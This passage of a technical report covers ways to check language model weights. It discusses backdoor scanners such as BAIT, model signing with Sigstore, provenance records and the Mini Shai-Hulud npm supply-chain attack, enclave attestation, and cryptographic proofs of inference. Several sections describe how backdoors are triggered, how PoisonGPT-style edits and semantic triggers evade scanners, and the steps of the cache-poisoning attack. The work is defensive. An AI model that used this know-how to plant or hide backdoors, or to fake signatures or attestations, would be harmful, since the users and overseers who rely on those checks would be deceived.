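Searching for triggers worked better on the larger models, but trying every possible phrase is as impractical with the weights as at an endpoint. BAIT, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, avoids this by looking for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes the model write "Michael! He is the best!". Starting the model's answer with "Michael" then tends to make the rest of the sentence unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary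 as the first token of an answer and checks whether the model continues with a suspiciously predictable sequence.

BAIT scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in both versions of the programme's detection round for large language models. In its developers' wider test on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it found fewer backdoors than these scores suggest and didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. They were comparing it with their own scanner, so an independent comparison would be useful. BAIT also assumes that a backdoor produces a fixed output, so it would be a poor choice for finding one that inserts varied flaws into code.

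An AUC of 0.95 means that a clean model looks more suspicious than a backdoored one in about 5% of pairs. It also doesn't determine how many clean models a tester would flag at a particular threshold. These false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. If 1 in 1,000 models on a hub has a backdoor, a scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 90 backdoored models and 999 clean ones out of 100,000.

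Some clean models also contain what the programme calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like a deliberate backdoor. A scanner may be right to flag a natural trojan as a weakness, but its presence isn't evidence of tampering.

Despite BAIT's perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem. They cite the enormous number of possible inputs and newer attacks that use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. One such attack edits the weights to make a topic like computer science the trigger. BAIT's results show that a scanner can reliably distinguish clean models from those with one kind of backdoor, but an attacker can choose another kind.

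### OWASP's view of static inspection

A scanner can often find malicious code in a model file, and a comparison with a trusted copy can reveal a single altered weight. In its 2025 supply chain entry, OWASP calls models "binary black boxes" and says that static inspection offers little security assurance. That is too pessimistic about these two checks, but fair for a tester who has only the weights of a large language model and no trusted copy. TrojAI's weight statistics worked best on much smaller models, and the methods that succeeded on language models had to run them. Even those methods are not guaranteed to work, because the undetectability theorem was proved for simpler networks and does not settle how well attackers could hide a backdoor in a language model.

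Running such a scanner is still worthwhile. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a downloaded model has a fixed-output backdoor like the ones in Microsoft's tests. If a scanner that detects 88% of these backdoors finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.12%. If the 1% chance is instead of a backdoor with a trigger based on meaning, which the scanner would rarely find, it stays close to 1%.

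## Signatures, build records and component lists

If an attacker replaced both the weights and their published checksum, an earlier copy of the checksum would reveal the change, but few testers have one. Developers can help by publishing signed records that anyone can check without access to the build pipeline. These records can show who approved the files, how they were built and what went into them.

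*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats every such record as a claim by somebody. A developer might claim that a model has a certain hash, came from a certain process, or achieved a certain score on a test. The signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true, so users know whom to stop trusting if it turns out to be false.

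### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

Suppose the developer of the chatbot's model signs its three files with OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), the standard behind the manifest described earlier. The usual method relies on Sigstore. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., ICML 2025) explains how it works.

1. The signing program hashes each file, which gives 5b0e, 91d7 and c42a.
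2. It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest in a fixed format, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It creates a private key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature.
4. The developer logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that confirms who they are.
5. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
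6. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which it no longer needs afterwards.
7. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.
8. The developer publishes the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in a separate file next to the model.

Because the key is short-lived, thieves have little to steal. Developers can also use OMS with an ordinary long-lived key, but then they have to protect it for years, and their signatures may not appear in the public log.

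Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that makes it easy to prove that the log contains a particular entry. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries a, b, c and d, and ‖ for joining two values:

root = H(H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)))

To prove that c is in the log, Rekor supplies H(d) and H(H(a) ‖ H(b)). The tester hashes c, combines it with these two values and checks that the result equals the root. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 such values. Changing any entry would change the root, so nobody can rewrite the log unnoticed.

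The Rekor log doesn't prevent anyone from signing a bad model. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare it with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that followed a 2011 break-in at the website certificate issuer DigiNotar. Website owners can search those logs for certificates they never requested. Model developers can likewise search Rekor for signatures that someone else made in their name, but this protects users only if developers do the search.

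Signing a model takes little time beyond hashing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed Llama-3.1-405B, a model of almost 2.3 terabytes, in about 32 minutes on a large server, and all but 0.6 seconds of that was hashing. An 8-billion-parameter model took 1.5 seconds in total. Verification added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time.

### Whose signature to expect

A tester who verifies the model must enter the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it, for example a release email address at the developer's company, with Google as the provider. The program checks that the certificate names this identity, that the signature is valid for the manifest, and that each file's hash matches the one listed there. CoSAI recommends settling the identity before checking the files.

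The signer's identity matters because anyone can make a valid signature. Suppose the attacker changes the refund deadline and signs the altered model with their own email account. The altered weights hash to 08f3, which is the value in the manifest. The signature matches the certificate and Rekor contains the entry, but the certificate names the wrong signer. If Huynh and Hardouin had signed PoisonGPT, a user who didn't check for a particular signer would have seen a successful verification.

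Testers should get the signer's expected identity from the contract, the developer's own documentation or an earlier release. Copying it from the model's download page is no safer than copying a checksum from there. Unlike a checksum, the identity usually stays the same between releases, so a tester who recorded it last year can use it to check a new model.

They also need to know whether this developer signs its models, because an attacker who controls the page can delete the signature file. A missing signature is a warning if the developer has signed every previous release, but it's normal for most models.

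Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could sign models automatically during upload, using publishers' existing logins. This would probably lead many more publishers to sign. But an attacker who takes over a publisher's hub account might then be able to sign as that publisher too, and the signature would no longer expose the joint replacement. The risk is realistic, since researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues.

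A signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but continuing to edit templates and metadata. The paper's attack works through those unsigned files. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would block the attack.

### How many developers sign their models

Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits on fewer than 2% of Hugging Face models. Commit signing is an older system in which publishers manage their own long-lived keys, and both studies predate OMS, so the figure doesn't measure how many developers use OMS. It does suggest that few publishers sign when signing takes extra effort. The main registry for Python packages had a similar experience with signatures made using publisher-managed keys and dropped support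 for them in 2023, partly because users couldn't verify many of them.

According to CoSAI, every model published in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand on the servers that download the models. Red Hat distributes a tool that verifies a model before the server starts it, but only for services that an operator has marked.

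### Signatures and converted models

The developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed versions that volunteers make. A volunteer can sign the compressed file too, but this proves only who published it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. CoSAI encourages developers to chain signatures so that the record of a converted model refers to the original. That makes the converter's claim easier to follow, but a tester can confirm it only by repeating the conversion.

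Liu and Tsai measured how often published information is enough to reproduce a GGUF conversion. They examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained weights. None recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler, processor type and rounding settings, and the GGUF format has no field for it. Only 19 gave the release of llama.cpp, the conversion software.

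Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, from the published information alone. Two missing details mattered. One was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. The other, for some models, was the precision the converter had chosen for each tensor. Once they supplied these details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five on ARM processors.

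In this small sample, most of the mismatches came from missing records rather than tampering. The problem also looks fixable, since one compiler setting made the tested machines produce identical files and worsened the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. Much ordinary software can already be rebuilt identically. In one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, over 96% of the packages came out identical when testers rebuilt them.

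### Provenance attestations

A signed hash doesn't show where the file came from. A provenance attestation is a signed record of how, where and from what inputs somebody built it. Many of these records use the format of in-toto, an open framework for supply-chain records. An in-toto statement identifies files by their hashes and then makes a claim about them. For the chatbot's weights, it might contain:

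- File: model.safetensors, SHA-256 c42a
- Builder: a machine hosted by GitHub
- Source: the developer's repository, main branch
- Workflow: release.yml
- Input: the weights saved by the training run, SHA-256 c42a

If the developer also publishes a signed record from the end of training, outsiders can compare it with the packaged file, which could expose some edits made before hashing. Without that record, only an insider could make the comparison. The check works only if packaging isn't supposed to change the weights. CoSAI recommends two attestations so that outsiders can make this comparison.

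The build platform normally creates the record, so a tester has to decide how far to trust that platform. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for grading that trust. Build Level 1 requires only that the record exists. Level 2 requires the build to run on a hosted platform that signs the record. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds, so that no build can add false entries to another's cache, read the platform's signing secrets or influence a later build.

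At Level 2, a tester trusts every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 they trust the platform instead. They may still have to trust people at Level 3. On GitHub, developers have to use a shared workflow to reach that level, so the tester has to trust whoever controls the workflow.

### Records of training data

Even a perfect record of how a model was packaged doesn't show how it was trained. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. They propose that developers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, so that developers can later answer questions about the data without revealing the rest of it.

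1. The developer combines each document with a random number and hashes the result, so that the hash reveals nothing about the document.
2. A function with a secret key assigns each document a position in a Merkle tree, and the developer publishes the root.
3. When somebody asks about a document, the developer proves which position belongs to it, then shows whether the tree contains it there.

Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each later proof took tens of microseconds. But the proof covers only the developer's list, so a dishonest developer could train on a poisoned document and leave it out of the list. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no existing method for proving honest training works efficiently for large models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies the same gap.

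Even an honest developer's list is also limited to questions about documents the tester already has. A tester who doesn't know which 250 web pages an attacker poisoned can't ask about them.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

In May 2026, attackers published malicious software packages with genuine provenance attestations. Their first target in this wave was TanStack, an open-source project that makes libraries for building websites. Programmers download these libraries from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and one has more than 12 million downloads a week.

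TanStack used GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts on GitHub's machines. Its release workflow received a short-lived identity token, so it didn't need a stored password. It could exchange the token for permission to publish on npm and for a Sigstore certificate. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) and the SLSA project's account describe the attack.

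1. On May 10, the attacker copied one of TanStack's repositories under another name and proposed a change to the original. An automatic check of package sizes ran the attacker's code with the permissions of TanStack's own repository.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of components that later builds reuse to save time.
3. The files sat there for eight hours, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. Then a maintainer merged other changes, which started the release workflow, and the workflow loaded the poisoned cache.
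4. The malicious code searched the build machine's memory, found the identity token and used it to publish directly to npm.

Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on May 11, the attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The workflow's tests failed, so it never reached its own publishing step, but the malicious versions were already public.

The attestations were cryptographically valid because the attacker had used TanStack's real token to get them. They also correctly named the repository, workflow and branch that the packages came from, so a user who checked all of this would still have installed the malware.

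The malware stole passwords and access tokens from the machines that installed it, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages. VentureBeat reports that it reached 172 packages within 48 hours, including software from Mistral AI that programmers use to connect to its models. Mistral found that the attack involved a developer's device but none of its infrastructure. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers entered the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

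Outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. A scanner from the security company Socket flagged all 84 TanStack versions within six minutes by examining their contents. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day, and attackers have continued to use the method. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, again with valid provenance.

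### The dispute over Build Level 3

The security company StepSecurity announced that the TanStack packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quoted this, and VentureBeat paraphrased it. By this account, attackers had defeated a high level of protection.

The SLSA project disagrees, saying that a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this attack. It accepts that the signatures were valid, but says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The attack also broke all three isolation rules, since one build poisoned another's cache, persisted through it and reached the signing identity.

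SLSA has a reason to defend its framework, but its reading fits the published rules better. A level describes how a platform protects its builds, and a valid signature doesn't show that the platform protected them that way. StepSecurity's more general point holds on either reading. The company said in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance identifies the pipeline, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

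Checking the signature therefore isn't enough. A tester also has to find out which platform made the record and whether it really isolates its builds. Checking the builder's identity wouldn't have helped TanStack's users, because the builder was the expected one. SLSA suggests watching for packages that appear during failed builds, which would have revealed this attack within minutes. The project adds that even Level 3 doesn't show that the source code or build settings were written in good faith.

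### What the attack means for model weights

The malicious packages contained software, and nobody has reported that the attack altered a model's weights. But model signing can depend on the same kind of token. In the process Sigstore recommends, a training workflow receives a certificate for its own identity and signs the model automatically. If malicious code gets into that workflow and reads the token, it can change the weights from c42a to 08f3 and sign the result as the developer. Verification will then succeed, even for a tester who expects exactly the right identity.

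The defences work less well on model weights. Socket's scanner could find the TanStack malware quickly because each package contained a large, heavily disguised program, whereas an altered weight is just another number. The malware also accidentally broke TanStack's tests, and TanStack acknowledged that it might otherwise have taken far longer to discover the attack. An edit like PoisonGPT's probably wouldn't break anything.

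SLSA also recommends independent rebuilders, who build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. A poisoned cache on TanStack's side wouldn't affect them. This can work for converting model weights, as Liu and Tsai showed, but few outsiders could repeat the training of a large model. They would need the data, months of computing time and a training process that produces exactly the same weights each time.

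### Bills of materials

After an attack like this, a company needs to know quickly whether it uses any of the affected packages. It can check a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components, models and datasets in a system. CycloneDX, a common format for these lists, has a machine learning version called ML-BOM. SPDX, an international standard, can also be used. The chatbot's list might include the three model files, the base model, the fine-tuning dataset and the version of each software library.

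The developer or operator usually writes the component list, and a tester has to trust that it is complete. The list identifies particular weights only if it includes their hash. If the chatbot's model is listed only as "Llama-3.1 8B", the description fits both the altered and unaltered weights. An attacker can also edit an unsigned list.

The public information behind these lists is often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found a base model listed for 29.6% and a training dataset for 7.1%. If a popular dataset turns out to contain poisoned documents, most users won't be able to tell from this metadata whether their model was trained on it.

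### Which tampering each record exposes

The table assumes that a file holder has the altered copy, knows the developer's signing identity and expects the developer to publish these records.

| Tampering | Signature | Provenance attestation | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit after publication | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the list includes the weights' hash and the attacker can't change it |
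| Joint replacement | Exposed, unless the attacker can sign as the developer | Exposed, unless the attacker can use the developer's build platform | Exposed only if the list includes the weights' hash and the developer signed it |
| Edit before hashing | Not exposed, unless the developer also signed the weights before the edit | Exposed only if the record shows an unexpected builder, source or input | Exposed only if the list names a component already known to be bad |
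| Swap at serving | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

Signatures help most when an attacker replaces both the weights and their published hash. If the attacker changed the weights before they were hashed, a provenance attestation can help if the attacker worked outside the normal build process, but not if they ran their code inside it, as the TanStack attacker did. Poisoned web pages can enter the training data through the normal steps, leaving nothing unusual in the build record.

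Signatures, build records and component lists don't show which weights an endpoint has loaded. An operator can verify the developer's signature when the server starts, which protects the operator against an intruder who replaced the file earlier. But a tester at the endpoint has to trust the operator's claim that it verified the signature.

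## Verification that needs the operator's cooperation or inside access

A signature covers a file, but a customer's answers come from whatever weights the server has in memory. To firmly establish that those weights match the signed file, a tester needs something from the operator, such as a login to the server, a random seed or a report signed by a processor.

### Hashing the weights on the server

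An inspector with access to the serving machine can hash the file that the chatbot's program loads and compare the result with an independent reference. This can expose a swap at serving, an edit after publication or a joint replacement.

If the inspector hashes the file before the server loads it, someone can replace the file in between. A loading program can close this gap by hashing the same bytes it copies into memory and refusing to start if the hash is wrong. Hashing the memory later is less useful because many serving programs split the weights among several processors or convert them to a lower precision, so the bytes no longer match the file's. The inspector also has to examine the loading program, since an altered one could display the expected hash and load different weights.

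An operator may run the chatbot on many servers. If 5 out of 50 have the altered weights and the inspector hashes 3 at random, the chance that all 3 are clean is (45 × 44 × 43)/(50 × 49 × 48), or about 72%. Hashing takes only minutes per server, so the inspector should check all 50. A server may also load a different file when it restarts after the inspection, so the loading program should record the file's hash every time it starts.

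### Auditing keys, logs and build machines

To trace an edit made before the packaged weights were hashed, an auditor needs records from the build pipeline. For example, the training program might have recorded the hash c42a when it saved the weights at 14:02, and the packaging program might have recorded a different hash, 08f3, at 16:30. If the storage log shows that a build machine wrote to the file at 15:10, the auditor can find out what software that machine was running and who had logged in.

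An auditor can also compare the signatures made in the developer's name with the releases the developer approved, and ask whether one employee can change the release workflow and approve a release alone.

This evidence depends on complete and accurate records. An attacker with administrator rights can delete log entries, so logs are more convincing if a separate system with different administrators keeps them. An attack that goes through the normal release workflow, as Mini Shai-Hulud did, may leave entries that look routine. Without a hash recorded at the end of training, the auditor can only establish who had the opportunity to change the file.

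### Why retraining seldom produces the same file

An auditor who distrusts the logs could repeat the training and check whether the result hashes to 08f3. This would be expensive, and it would almost certainly produce a third checksum even without tampering, because computers round numbers as they add them.

Developers often train models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can store 256 and 258 but not 257. A result of 257 rounds to 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order:

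- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Training involves enormous numbers of such sums, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of processor, how many there are and how they share the work. Programs often add in a more precise format, which makes the rounding errors smaller but doesn't remove them. A rounding difference in one step slightly changes a weight, and the next step starts from the changed weight. If even one bit of the final weights differs, the checksum changes.

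The same effect appears when a finished model runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. The order of additions changes with the batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. *MarginGate* (2026) found that a different batch size changed between 0.32% and 1.27% of tokens across five models and three benchmarks, counting only positions where all earlier tokens matched.

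Engineers can avoid this by fixing the order in which numbers are added. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted routines that keep this order the same whatever the batch size. Karvonen and colleagues note that repeated runs can then match exactly if the model, software and processor type stay the same. These results are for running models. Training a large model is harder to repeat because thousands of processors exchange partial sums for months, and some fail along the way.

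Disputes would take much less computation to settle if runs were exactly repeatable. In refereed delegation, two parties run the same computation and find the first step where their results differ, and a referee repeats only that step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on proving what a model computed, points out that this requires a deterministic computation and an honest party with the weights.

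### Proof-of-learning and training transcripts

If exact repetition isn't possible, a verifier can repeat parts of the training and accept an approximate match. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) traces this idea, called proof-of-learning, to a 2021 paper. The trainer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between them. The verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones.

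Proof-of-learning was meant to show that a model's owner had done the work of training it. Its inventors argued from experiments that faking the training record for a stolen model would take as much work as training a model honestly, but later researchers found ways to do it with less. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reports that some of the early attacks weren't reproducible and that others worked only against weakened checks, which a change of settings would repair. But it finds the method even less robust than those attacks suggested, and concludes that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

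*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets a different goal, closer to the tester's problem. The developer trained the model and knows how, and the verifier wants to know whether the developer has handed over the true training record, or transcript. The paper suggests making developers commit to their data and settings at the start of training, for example by publishing a hash, so that they can't invent a more convenient record afterwards.

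In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), the transcript consists of the training data, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier runs tests on it that need little compute, then selects suspicious segments for retraining, along with some chosen at random. If any retrained weight differs from the saved one by more than a tolerance ε, the transcript may be false. The paper reports that the combined tests catch every attack then published against proof-of-learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* says that the researchers tested attacks only one at a time, and lists scaling such checks to today's training runs as an open problem.

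A verifier can use the transcript to detect an edit made after training without having to retrain anything, because the last checkpoint and the published file have different hashes. An attacker could instead make the edit before the last checkpoint, so that both files hash to 08f3. Retraining that segment with a tolerance of ε = 0.001 would still reveal a weight changed from 0.23 to 0.61. But an edit spread over millions of weights might change each by less than 0.001 and pass.

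Retraining randomly chosen segments is also a poor way to find a single bad one. If the verifier retrains 10 of 1,000 segments, it has a 1% chance of including the bad one and uses about 1% of the original training compute. And if the developer honestly recorded 250 poisoned web pages, retraining on them will reproduce the backdoor and the transcript will pass.

Few developers would give an outsider all their data and checkpoints. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to training. For models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, proving the operations it covers took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per 512-token challenge. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so at this speed they could prove only a tiny sample of the training.

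### How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a processor signs a report of what it has loaded, which anyone can check without being on site. This relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the machine that the processor isolates and encrypts so that even the operator can't see or change what happens inside. The details vary by manufacturer, but a check of the chatbot's weights could go as follows.

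1. The operator publishes the source code of the serving program. Outsiders read it, build it themselves and compute the hash that the finished program should have.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the firmware and the program, which means that it hashes them and stores the results where the program can't alter them.
3. The program loads the weights, hashes them and stops if the result isn't c42a.
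4. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave.
5. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the hash of the weights, the public key and a random number from the tester. The signing key never leaves the chip.
6. The tester checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, compares the measurements with the expected ones, and looks for the random number, which shows that the report isn't an old one.
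7. The tester encrypts prompts with the public key from the report, so only the program inside that enclave can read and answer them.

Attestation stops an operator from hashing a clean copy of the weights while using an altered copy to produce answers, because the measured program hashes the same weights it uses, and encryption ties the answers to that program. But the processor attests only to the program, and the program attests to the weights, so a tester who hasn't checked the program's source code doesn't know whether the reported hash belongs to the weights that produce the answers.

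### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version of this for safety tests. An auditor may not want to show the test questions to the developer, who may not want to show the weights to the auditor, so both send their files encrypted to an enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a record linking the score to hashes of the model and the test. Later, when a user talks to the model, another enclave checks that the weights match the record and aborts if they don't. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the score.

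The system can also quantize a model inside an enclave and sign a record that links the original's hash to the quantized version's. This would help with the conversion problem described earlier, because users would no longer have to trust the volunteer or repeat the conversion.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a full-precision version on a GPU without an enclave. 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. (The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but by its own prices that is the ratio between a CPU without an enclave and the GPU.) Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as five times on GPUs that support enclaves.

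### Support on AI processors

Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead on such a GPU. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs support enclaves, and the researchers ran Llama-3-8B on one H100, a Hopper GPU, with and without an enclave. The enclave reduced speed from 117 to 99 tokens per second (about 15%) with a single request at a time, and from 971 to 943 (less than 3%) with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service works.

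An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, but a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the GPU technology they considered couldn't protect a model spread over several GPUs, so the 3% figure may not apply to the largest models.

The main obstacle may be getting providers to cooperate, rather than speed. Cai and colleagues point out that providers have to choose to offer attestation, open their serving software to inspection and publish hashes that users can compare.

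### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in whoever made the chip. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the rented machines, so a tester who suspects Amazon's own service would gain little from an attestation report from Amazon.

Researchers have also broken enclaves in several ways. Schnabl and colleagues mention three kinds of attack:

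- Side-channel attacks work out secrets from indirect effects, such as how long an operation takes.
- Active attacks interfere with the machine while the protected program is running.
- Memory aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory, which can let an attacker reach protected data through the unprotected address.

Some attacks only reveal data, which harms privacy but doesn't change the weights. An attack that extracted the signing key would be much worse for the tester, because the attacker could then sign a report for any weights. Operators are well placed to attempt this, since they can keep the machine in their own data centre for as long as they like.

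The measurements include the firmware version, so testers can reject reports from firmware with a known flaw. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers and letting users choose which to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it also increases the risk of theft, because an attacker needs to break only one enclave to leak the weights.

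### Proving an answer mathematically

Cryptographic proofs of inference let a user check an answer without trusting a chip. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value tied to the weights much as a checksum is. For each answer, the operator computes a proof, and the user checks it against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) emphasises that a proof certifies the requested computation only if it covers the model, the input and the calculation together.

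Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and a classic test shows how a verifier can check a product without computing it. Say the operator claims that AB = C, with a semicolon between rows:

- A = [1, 2; 3, 4]
- B = [5, 6; 7, 8]
- C = [19, 22; 43, 51]

The verifier chooses random numbers, here r = (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br is (17, 23), so A(Br) is (63, 143). But Cr is (63, 145), so C is not the product of A and B. The last number in C should be 50. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this test takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing the product in the usual way takes 69 billion. Solberg's system uses a more elaborate method called sumcheck, which also relies on random challenges, and adds cryptographic commitments so the verifier doesn't need the matrices.

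Such proofs need exact arithmetic, which ordinary inference doesn't provide because of the rounding described earlier. Solberg replaces the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has a single correct result. The proof then works with remainders modulo a prime near 2 billion, which makes it faster but could let a cheating operator pass off a wrong result as correct. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 equals 2, so the operator could claim that the sum is 2. The system therefore has to prove that every number stays small enough to prevent this.

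### FlashProve and Sable

Proofs for large models have become much faster. According to Solberg, the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, which implies about 13 minutes for a 2,000-token answer. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days for an answer of that length, but that estimate treats the 803 seconds as the time for each token.

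In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a provable inference prototype developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Solberg's *Sable*, from the same month, proves inference for smaller models over longer texts.

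| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 41 to 65 tokens per second |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 135 to 346 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 to 40 seconds on one core |
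| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overheads in the table have different baselines. Help Net Security compares FlashProve with vLLM, while Solberg compares Sable with his own slower program for running the integer model. He puts Sable's overhead relative to a standard program at about 90 times. A proof for a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents.

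Sable suits open-weight models best. A tester can download the file with checksum c42a, convert it to the integer version with Solberg's program, compute the commitment and compare it with the operator's. If the commitments match, a valid proof shows that the answer came from those weights. Sable isn't safe for secret weights, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

Outsiders can't recompute a closed model's commitment. But if an evaluator tests a model and records its commitment, customers can later check that their answers come from the same weights. The operator has to repeat FlashProve's 39-minute preparation after about 16 million requests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

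FlashProve normally proves only the next token for each request. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's top-ranked choice. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that it accepts a reply the operator has cut short as a complete one. Sable covers every generated token, the sampling and where the reply ends.

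Both systems prove what the integer model computes, so an operator has to serve that model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic scored 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every token. An honest operator who served the ordinary model would therefore fail the strict check. The most likely token differed between Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original at 13.7% of positions, though the integer version's MMLU benchmark score was only slightly lower, at 81.8% compared with 83.2%.

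Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims in *FlashProve-Next* to produce proofs without changing how the operator serves the model. This would remove the biggest practical objection, but the evidence so far is thin. A proof on a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the proof hides the weights is unfinished.

Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype, doesn't maintain the code, and hasn't announced plans to use it for its Claude models. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model, according to Infobae, but hasn't published its code. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

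### Checking part of the computation

An operator can avoid most of this work by proving only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then asks for the values along random paths through the network and the weights that connect them. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. The proof was about 3.4 MB and took 12 milliseconds to check.

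Checking a few paths through the network could expose a substituted model, because it would produce wrong values almost everywhere. But each path passes through very few of the weights, so this check would probably miss a single weight changed from 0.23 to 0.61.

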